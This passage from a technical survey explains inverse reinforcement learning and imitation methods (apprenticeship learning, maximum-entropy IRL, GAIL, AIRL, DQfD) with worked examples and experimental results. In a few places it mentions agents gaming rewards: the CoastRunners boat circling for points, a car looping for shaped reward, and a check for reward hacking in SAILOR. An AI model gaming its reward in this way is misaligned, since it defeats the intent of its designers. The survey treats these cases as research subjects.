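since the length of w* is at most 1. The learner's return is thus within ε of the expert's under the expert's own reward. The argument holds for every permitted w*, so the program never has to know which one is true, and the weights from its last round may look nothing like the expert's.

The guarantee is only as good as the list of features. If the method were applied to CoastRunners with the game's score as the only feature, a boat that circled the lagoon in five games out of six and scored nothing in the sixth would count as a perfect apprentice. The lagoon boat scored 20 percent more than human players, so, leaving discounting aside, its average over the six games would match theirs exactly. Adding progress around the course as a feature would break the match, but the designer would have to think of it first. Abbeel and Ng prove that small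 departures from the weighted-sum assumption worsen the result only slightly, but leaving out an important feature is a large departure.

They also tested how many demonstrations the method needs, using a grid of 128 × 128 cells divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Each move had a 30 percent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few expert trajectories. A program that copied the expert's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. This makes sense because the reward consists of 64 numbers, while a policy has to specify an action for each of 16,384 cells. But the learner also had an exact model of the grid to plan with, while the copying program had only the recordings, so some of the advantage must come from the model.

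### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator in which the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other traffic. At each decision it can steer to one of three lanes or drive off the road on the left or right. It can't brake, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. Of the 15 features, five recorded the car's position across the road and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, from seven car lengths on one side to two on the other.

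One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. "Nice" driving avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred lanes further to the right. "Nasty" driving hit as many cars as possible. The nice right-lane style stayed in that lane but swerved off the road to avoid cars, while the nasty right-lane style drove beside the road and returned to the lane to hit them. The fifth style stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

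| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced all five styles, including the dangerous ones, and its lane choices mostly matched too. In the nice style, for example, the demonstrator spent 59.8 percent of the time in the right lane and the learner 60.4 percent. Two minutes of driving is far less data than Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires. For 15 features, it takes about 19,000 recorded trajectories to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a return within a tenth of the largest possible one. The theorem covers the worst case, and the highway was evidently much easier.

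The inferred weights are less trustworthy than the behaviour. Most have sensible signs, but the demonstrator of the middle-lane style was indifferent to other cars, and the weight for hitting them still came out slightly positive. In the nice style the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left, yet the weights for the two lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng say that the theory guarantees nothing about the weights. They also had no written-down true reward to score the results against, so they judged the styles by eye and by comparing features. The traffic differed on every drive, but the highway and the learner's car were always the same, so the experiment hardly tested whether the inferred rewards would carry over to new situations.

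### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

People do not drive optimally, and their choices vary. Matching such a driver's average features generally requires a mixture of policies, and many different mixtures would work. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Abbeel and Ng gave no principled way to choose among these mixtures. They used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features. The principle selects the most spread-out of these distributions, which adds no preference among trajectories beyond what matching the features requires.

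In an environment without randomness, this principle leads to a simple formula. If f(ζ) is the total of each feature along a trajectory ζ, and θ is the list of reward weights, then

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward. A demonstrator can make mistakes under this model, but expensive mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones.

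Learning means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The logarithm of one trajectory's probability is θ·f(ζ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature total that the model predicts. Averaged over the recordings, the gradient is therefore

(average features in the demonstrations) − (average features the model expects).

Suppose two routes differ only in that one has a left turn, and drivers take that one 30 percent of the time. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model predicts 50 percent, so the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the weight goes down. It settles at ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, where the model predicts 30 percent. The model's expected number of left turns then matches the drivers' average, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. The model also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all routes equally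 likely and so cannot explain drivers who favour one of them.

A city has far too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by calculating backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road under the model. They need an approximation when actions have random outcomes, but not on a road map, where a turn always leads to the same street.

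They fitted the model to the GPS traces of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each type. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. In the tests, the model had to predict the route from the trip's start and end points.

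The route predicted by the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a program that always chose the fastest route. It agreed on at least 90 percent of the distance in 53 percent of trips, against 43 percent for the fastest route. Two earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning came in between. One of them chose each turn with a probability that depended on the best route available after it. If three equally good routes lead to the destination and two of them share their first street, this method gives those two a probability of 25 percent each and the other 50 percent, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the real routes was almost three times as high under the maximum-entropy model as under the turn-by-turn method.

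These gains are useful but modest, and they come from real data, which few experiments of that period had. Assuming that drivers simply hurry explains most of what the cabs did. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used the approach to predict a driver's next turn and the destination of a half-finished trip. Both papers test prediction in a city the model has already seen, where it can predict accurately even if it has learned the wrong reward.

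### Two rewards for one route

Suppose a driver can commute across town by two routes. The ring road takes 12 minutes and has 2 traffic lights, while the road through the centre takes 18 minutes and has 9. The driver takes the ring road. A driver who cares only about time would make this choice, and so would one who cares only about avoiding traffic lights.

The driver now moves to another town, where the ring road takes 20 minutes and has 2 lights, while the centre takes 14 minutes and has 6 lights. The reward based on time favours the centre, and the one based on lights favours the ring road. A robot taxi that learned its reward in the first town cannot tell which route the driver would prefer.

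Recording how often the driver takes each route doesn't determine the driver's reward. Let a be the penalty for a minute and b the penalty for a light, and suppose that the driver took the ring road on 90 percent of mornings in the first town. The maximum-entropy model then gives 6a + 7b = ln 9, or about 2.2, which is one equation with two unknowns. The model predicts that the driver will go through the centre of the new town 90 percent of the time if only minutes are penalised, but 22 percent of the time if only lights are.

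Observing the driver for a few weeks in the second town would supply the missing equation. If the driver goes each way equally often there, then 6a = 4b, and the two equations give a ≈ 0.13 and b ≈ 0.20. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this for demonstrators who choose better actions exponentially more often. They showed that demonstrations of the same reward resolve the ambiguity if they come from sufficiently different environments or are made under two different discount factors. The Pittsburgh data had some of this variety, because the drivers had the same preferences on trips to thousands of destinations.

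Some of the ambiguity is harder to see. Suppose a city has a river, and someone adds 5 to the reward for crossing the bridge to the north bank and subtracts 5 for coming back. Every route between the same two places gains or loses the same total, so the driver's behaviour does not change and an observer cannot tell the new reward from the original. This is the special form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, if the starting point and the environment's dynamics stay fixed, the ambiguity in the exponential model comes only from these shaping terms and from changes to the reward in situations that the demonstrator never reaches.

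The terms cancel only on the map where the learner inferred them. If roadworks turn the bridge traffic back to the south bank, a car can collect 5 points on each attempt and never lose them, so it would circle like the boat in the lagoon.

If two rewards produce the same behaviour, the recordings have the same distribution under both, so no estimation method can distinguish the rewards from those recordings alone, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses. Economists who infer preferences from people's choices face the same problem and deal with it by adding an assumption, commonly by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this approach to a wider range of assumptions, under which standard prediction methods can recover the reward. The recovered reward is exact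 if the assumption is true, but the recordings cannot confirm that it is.

Other recent work aims for less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward under which the players of a game respond to each other approximately as they would under the true one. Even this can be impossible if the learner sees only one fixed pair of policies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who may also be unsure what the agent believes about the world, and examines what range of actions remains possible in new circumstances.

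### Goals or mistakes?

The commuter in the example pursued consistent goals fairly sensibly. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can conclude without assuming this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π completely knows only that p(R) = π.

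Any reward function can satisfy this equation, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given. Another absurd solution gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and combines it with a planner that picks the largest immediate reward. A third takes the correct explanation and reverses both the reward and the planner, so a careful driver who wants to avoid collisions becomes one who wants collisions but plans so badly that none ever happen. These two drivers behave identically in every town, so moving the driver to a new town, which separated minutes from traffic lights, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a robot adopts, there is a reward consistent with the evidence under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

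Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring simple theories does not rule out silly ones like the collision-loving driver. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given the shortest program for any explanation that fits, a few more lines can apply its planner to its reward to get the policy, then wrap that policy in one of the absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one available. Reversing the signs also adds very little length.

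The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such effects and their correct sizes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the greater length is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove. They also admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Their claim is about languages that people would regard as reasonable, but nobody has defined what makes a language reasonable.

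In practice, the result matters much more for some uses of inverse reinforcement learning than for others. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice matches the expert's return under every set of weights, including the true weights and their negatives. A learner that only has to do as well as the demonstrator in the same environment therefore doesn't need to know which weights are true. That knowledge becomes necessary when the learner is supposed to do better than the demonstrator, because it must then decide which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

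People make such decisions about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions and see "no reason for despair", because with a few of them, the rest might be learned from data. The exponential model of the taxi drivers is one example. It rules out the collision-loving driver because it assumes that drivers are more likely to earn high rewards than low ones.

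The assumption that people err at random is crude. Their errors are systematic, and an algorithm that models them as random will mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose an impatient driver values a parking space by the office door at 5 and a distant one at 1, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step. If the near space takes ten steps longer to reach, it is worth only 5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 to the driver, who takes the distant one. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour and a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that the near space is worth at most 1.1, less than a quarter of its real value. More recordings of the same choice would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

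Such errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour are called misspecification. Skalse and Abate studied them directly in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). One alternative is to infer the biases along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Evans and colleagues that does this for specific biases, including short-sighted planning, but each new bias needs its own model.

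### A demonstrator who wants to teach

In the methods so far, the demonstrator performs the task while the learner watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a person who knows about the learner should behave differently. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot's goal is to serve the human, which also avoids a problem with the simpler setup, where the robot could adopt the human's goals as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

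Their example is a human who wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot expects expert behaviour, so it infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ was 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would have lost 0.02 at the start and gained 4.1 later.

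This human does best by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), are exactly as good as 51 of each item, worth 51. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart deliberately from expert behaviour, contrary to what the standard algorithms assume.

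They tested the idea on a simulated robot that used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. An instructive demonstration also visits other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot's return fell short by less, and it estimated the reward more accurately, after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed the human was moderately reliable. If it assumed the human acted randomly, it learned nothing, and if it assumed the human acted perfectly, too many different rewards predicted the same path.

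The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret each path. Real users don't know this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a person and a robot would arrive at a shared understanding. Computing the best joint strategy also took a great deal of computation at first. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. The method also works with humans who are not perfectly rational, if the robot has a model of how they choose. In the larger problems that could now be solved, the simulated human still taught, and the robot earned more reward by treating the human's actions as lessons.

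## Matching the expert's behaviour with a learned classifier: generative adversarial imitation

Inferring a reward takes a lot of computation because a program can test a candidate reward only by training a policy on it and comparing the result with the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's highway program did this in each of its 30 rounds, but each round took little computation because the car had only five steering choices. A simulated walking robot may need millions of practice steps to learn one policy, and repeating that for every candidate reward quickly becomes impractical.

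### Updating the reward during practice

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reduced this work by updating the reward while the policy was still learning. It used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model, which requires a sum over all possible trajectories. That sum can be calculated for routes on a road map, but no comparable map exists of everything a robot arm might do. Finn and colleagues therefore estimated the sum from trajectories the robot had performed, giving less weight to those its policy was more likely to produce.

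The trajectories with the highest rewards dominate the sum, so the estimate is poor if the robot never produces any of them. The algorithm therefore alternates between updating the reward with a few new trajectories and improving the policy a little on that reward, which makes the next trajectories more informative. The reward is a neural network and needs no hand-picked features.

People guided the arm of a PR2 research robot through each of two tasks 25 to 30 times. The trained robot placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial and succeeded at pouring almonds into a cup 84.7 percent of the time. An earlier method that did not adapt its sample of trajectories never succeeded at the plate task and succeeded at pouring 10 percent of the time. When the researchers wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

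The learned reward was less useful than the policy. When Finn and colleagues fixed the pouring reward and trained new policies on it for new cup positions, the robot succeeded only 34 percent of the time. It succeeded 84.7 percent of the time when they kept updating the reward while the robot practised with the new positions. They concluded that on hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

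### Matching everything the expert does

If the user only wants a policy, why infer a reward at all? Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from this question, and their method is known as GAIL. They described a policy by its occupancy measure, the distribution of state-action pairs that an agent meets while following it. Scaled to add up to 1, it is

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

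where the sum runs over all time steps t. The policy's expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. A learner with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore earns the same return under every reward that depends on states and actions, and not only under weighted sums of hand-picked features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning may choose any reward function, the maximum-entropy policy for the reward it finds has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. A learner can therefore try to match that measure directly, without first finding a reward. Exact matching is a bad target in practice, because a few recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the state-action pairs the expert might produce, and an exact match would rule out all the others. Ho and Ermon needed a measure of difference that generalises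 from the recorded pairs to similar ones, so they used a classifier.

### The classifier as a reward

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real photographs. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. The classifier D receives a state-action pair and outputs its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The objective is

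min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_π is an average over the learner's pairs and E_E an average over the expert's. The full version adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, but Ho and Ermon switched it off in all but one of their tasks. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner practises with its current policy and records the pairs it meets.
2. The algorithm adjusts the classifier slightly to separate these pairs better from the expert's.
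3. It adjusts the policy by reinforcement learning with −log D as the reward, and limits how far the policy can change at once.

Each round changes both networks only a little, so the algorithm never has to run reinforcement learning to completion on a reward it is about to replace.

Suppose a state-action pair makes up a share p of the learner's behaviour and a share q of the expert's. If the classifier outputs D for this pair, the pair contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the objective. The derivative with respect to D, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero at D = p/(p + q), so that is the classifier's best output. It equals one half when the learner and the expert produce the pair equally often.

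The table applies this to an invented highway, where the only choice is the lane.

| Lane | Expert's share of time | Learner's share of time | Best D | Reward, −log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 20% | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Left | 10% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.18 |

The right lane has the highest reward because the learner uses it too little. If the learner then stayed there all the time, D for the right lane would rise to 0.63 and its reward would fall to 0.47, far below the rewards for the other lanes. The rewards stop favouring any lane only when the learner uses each lane as often as the expert does. D is then one half for every lane, and the objective reaches its minimum of 2 log ½, or about −1.39. Any mismatch raises the objective by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

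### Simulated robots

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. They trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on the true rewards and hid those rewards from the imitators. Each recorded trajectory supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, rescaled from the published averages so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100.

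| Task | Fewest trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Most trajectories | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 101 | 25 | 84 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 101 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 0 | 73 | 25 | 24 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | 76 | 25 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 107 | 240 | 59 | 108 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | −61 | 18 | 98 | 89 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning on the five walking and running robots. Cloning did clearly better on Reacher, in which a simple arm reaches for a target, with only four trajectories. Ho and Ermon also tried two methods that match weighted sums of fixed features. One equalled the expert on Hopper with four trajectories, but both got only about halfway to the expert's performance on Humanoid and did worse than random on Ant. On the harder robots, it evidently matters that the classifier can represent complicated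 differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

The individual scores are less certain than they look. For the five walking and running robots, each score comes from a single trained policy. On Walker, cloning scored 89 with 11 trajectories but 24 with 25 trajectories, and more data should not lower the score that much.

GAIL's reward, −log D, is always positive, so an agent earns more the longer an episode lasts. On Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, the episode ends early if the robot falls, so the reward favours staying upright whether or not the agent imitates the expert. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared reward formulas on tasks of this kind in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* GAIL's formula did much better than the others, but its advantage disappeared when they corrected for episode length. They infer that this bias, more than imitation,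 had driven much of the learning. The bias cannot explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all episodes last equally long.

### Why practice helps

Cloning gives a policy no information about the states it drifts into, whereas GAIL trains its classifier on those states. When a robot leans further than the expert did, D rises towards 1 and the reward falls towards 0. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, so it also discourages the earlier action that caused the lean and encourages any action that brings the robot back. DAgger asks the expert for these corrections, while GAIL has to find them by trial and error.

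Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, worked out how this affects the return. They measure a task's length by its effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps if γ is 0.99. Their bound on the shortfall from the expert grows with H² for cloning but only with H for GAIL. The linear rate follows from the formula for the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's occupancy measure misplaces 1 percent of the total, the learner loses at most 0.01 × H, which equals the maximum reward for one step when H is 100.

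Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't make GAIL better overall. The two bounds start from different errors, and a small error in predicting actions is usually easier to achieve than a small error in the whole distribution of behaviour. They also state their quadratic rate for cloning in terms of individual recorded pairs. Counting whole demonstrations of H steps instead removes roughly one factor of H, which agrees with Foster and colleagues' linear rate.

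Results on human driving are mixed. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reported fewer collisions and less driving off the road with GAIL than with earlier imitation models in highway simulations. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), policies trained with GAIL stayed on the road for long stretches, unlike cloned policies. But *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (2023) reported more collisions with GAIL than with plain cloning, an average of 34.67 compared with 11.43. Controlled comparisons of the two approaches are still scarce, according to *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

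### What the practice costs

GAIL matched the HalfCheetah expert using about 200 recorded state-action pairs, but the learner practised for 25 million steps, and for 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to the practice needed to train the experts on the true reward. GAIL therefore removes the need to write a reward and requires few demonstrations, but it is poorly suited to a physical robot that wears out or a car that can crash.

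Ho and Ermon expected learning to become much faster if the policy started from one trained by behavioural cloning. Orsini and colleagues tested this in a study of more than 50 design choices, for which they trained over 500,000 agents, and found very little gain in most tasks. Because the classifier starts untrained, its first rewards quickly spoil the cloned policy. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from earlier policies as well as the current one, helped much more. Sen and Bhatnagar were still working on this problem in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (2025), nine years after GAIL appeared.

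Training can also be unstable, because each network's learning target changes as the other network learns. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms and compared them in one set-up in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*. They recommended considering methods without an adversarial classifier. Good settings may not carry over to demonstrations from real users. Orsini and colleagues found that the best reward formula for demonstrations from trained networks was not the best for those from people, although most researchers had tested only on demonstrations from networks.

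GAIL's objective is lowest when the learner behaves exactly as the expert does, so the classifier penalises departures that improve on the expert as well as mistakes. Better tuning would not remove this limit on performance, though a few of GAIL's scores exceed the expert's, by up to 8 percent.

### A reward that survives a change of body

GAIL also leaves no reward behind for later use. Once the learner on the invented highway matches the expert, every lane pays 0.69, and a new agent trained on that reward would have no reason to prefer any of them. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that it keeps the information. Their method is called AIRL. Written so that D is again high for the learner's pairs, the classifier is

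D(s, a) = π(a|s) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the known probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and f is the part that the algorithm trains. D still ends at one half when the learner matches the expert, but this now requires exp f(s, a) to equal the expert's probability of taking the action. On the highway, f would be log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for the right lane and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the left, so it still ranks the lanes.

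This f is a usable reward on the same road, but it ranks actions by how well they work there. In a maze it would reward turning left at a wall even after someone had moved the gap to the right. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h have the form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they can absorb whatever is specific to the training environment. The reward to keep is g, which depends on the state alone. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment has no randomness and its states are sufficiently connected. The assumption about the true reward removes an ambiguity that demonstrations from one environment could not resolve.

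The researchers tested transfer on a simulated four-legged "ant". The algorithm learned a reward from demonstrations of the intact ant running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned its body and crawled forwards on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy, moved to the damaged ant without further training, scored −58.8.

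The comparison with GAIL is unfair because only AIRL's ant could practise with its new body. A fairer control is AIRL with a reward that may also depend on actions. In that version, the ant also practised with its new body but failed to move forwards. In the maze test, the agent consistently reached the goal after the wall had moved only when the reward depended on state alone.

The restriction lowers performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On ordinary imitation of HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9, against 1,839.8 without the restriction and 1,642.8 for GAIL. A reward that ignores actions cannot, for example, penalise wasted effort. Even on the damaged ant, training with the learned reward produced well under half the score achieved with the true reward.

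### Learning to recover by search

Recent work keeps the classifier but reduces the practice needed by letting the robot try out actions in a learned simulator. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, start with a cloned policy that proposes the next eight actions. They add a world model, a network that predicts the results of those actions, and a reward model trained, like GAIL's classifier, to separate the expert's states from the learner's. Before acting, their system SAILOR tries many small corrections to the proposed plan inside the world model and concentrates on those with the highest predicted reward. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, then searches again. SAILOR also periodically trains the cloned policy on the search results, as in DAgger but with the search replacing the human expert.

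On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR succeeded more often than policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Cloning levelled off at about 100 demonstrations, and even with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR used, it still succeeded less often. An adversarial method without a world model did not match SAILOR's success rate even with five times as much practice.

Searching against a learned reward could lead to reward hacking. Jain and colleagues tested for this by letting the search consider up to eight times as many corrections as in training, and performance did not fall. Unlike the cloned policies, SAILOR had the advantage of practising in the environment. The results therefore suggest that some practice can help more than many extra demonstrations, at least where a robot can fail safely.

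## Demonstrations plus game score: deep Q-learning from demonstrations on 42 Atari games

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DQfD in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, first published in April 2017. Unlike cloning and GAIL, DQfD still used a hand-written reward, which was the Atari game's own score. Recordings of a human player sped up the learning and led the agents to parts of a game that they would rarely have reached by chance.

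DQfD addresses the poor early performance of reinforcement learning agents, but does not correct a wrong score. An agent that starts out acting at random plays terribly for millions of steps. This is harmless in a game, but nobody would let such an agent run a data centre or drive a car. Hester and colleagues pointed out that these systems often lack an accurate simulator for training, but do have logs of an earlier controller, human or machine, that performed reasonably well.

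### Deep Q-learning and its memory

A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates Q-values. In the Atari experiments it received the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and output one estimate for each of 18 joystick actions. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, but chose at random about 1% of the time.

Training relies on a consistency condition called the Bellman equation: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The loss for this step is

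(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ was 0.99. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is itself partly an estimate.

The agent stores its steps in a replay memory and trains on samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to learn from on their own. The loss doesn't depend on who chose the action, so a person's steps can go into the same memory, as long as the recording includes the score.

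The baseline in the experiments was a strong version of this method for its time. It sampled steps with large errors more often. It also chose the next action with the current network but took that action's value from an older copy, refreshed every 10,000 steps. This makes the value estimates less likely to be too high.

### Why Q-learning goes wrong on recordings

Q-learning alone fails as a way to train a Q-network on the recordings before it plays, because each recorded state shows only the one action the player took. The recordings provide no evidence about the other 17 actions, so the network's value estimates for them are arbitrary.

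Suppose the player jumped in some state, jumping is worth 1, and the network mistakenly gives ducking a value of 5. The target for the previous step uses the highest value in this state, so if that step earned nothing, its target is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. The step before that moves towards 4.90, and ten steps back the value is still about 4.5. A practising agent would soon try ducking, gain nothing and correct the estimate. During pre-training the agent does not practise, so the false value spreads backwards through the recording.

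DQfD prevents this with a margin loss, which Piot and colleagues had introduced in 2014:

J_E = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E).

The maximum runs over all actions a, and a_E is the player's action. The margin l is 0 for the player's action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the player went right, but the network values left at 2.0 and right at 1.5. With the margin added, left counts as 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 and right stays at 1.5, so the loss is 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3. If the value of right rose to 2.5, the agent would choose right as the player did, but the loss would still be 0.3. The loss is zero only when the value of right is at least 0.8 higher than the value of left.

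Once this holds throughout the recording, the player's action has the highest value in every recorded state. The Q-learning targets then use the value of the action the player took next. In the example, the value of ducking falls below that of jumping, so the targets no longer use the false 5.

### The other three losses

An agent trained only on the margin loss would copy the player, but its Q-values would not estimate future rewards. The loss compares actions only within a state, so values of 102.8 and 102.0 satisfy it as well as 2.8 and 2.0. The agent would therefore have no sensible estimates to improve once it began to practise. The one-step Q-learning loss provides these estimates by tying each value to the rewards and to the value of the next state.

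That loss moves information about a reward back by only one step at a time, which is slow if rewards are rare. DQfD therefore adds a ten-step version, whose target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ · max Q(s₁₀, a).

The ten-step loss adds up the ten rewards that the player received and uses an estimate only for the rewards after that. The remaining loss penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise a small set of recordings. The total loss is the sum of the one-step, ten-step and margin losses, plus the weight penalty multiplied by 0.00001.

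### Keeping the demonstrations in memory

The agent pre-trains for 750,000 updates on the recordings alone, then starts to play. When the memory is full, new steps overwrite the agent's own oldest steps but never the player's. The agent still applies all four losses to the player's steps, but it omits the margin loss for its own steps because its choices may not be correct.

DQfD relies mostly on prioritised sampling to set the balance between learning from the recordings and learning from the agent's own play. The chance of drawing a step is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where δ is the step's latest error, the difference between target and estimate. The constant ε is 1 for the player's steps and 0.001 for the agent's. If both have zero error, a player's step is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as an agent's. If both have an error of 1, it is only 1.3 times as likely. The agent therefore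 keeps training on the recordings, but trains more on its own steps when their errors are large.

### Forty-two games

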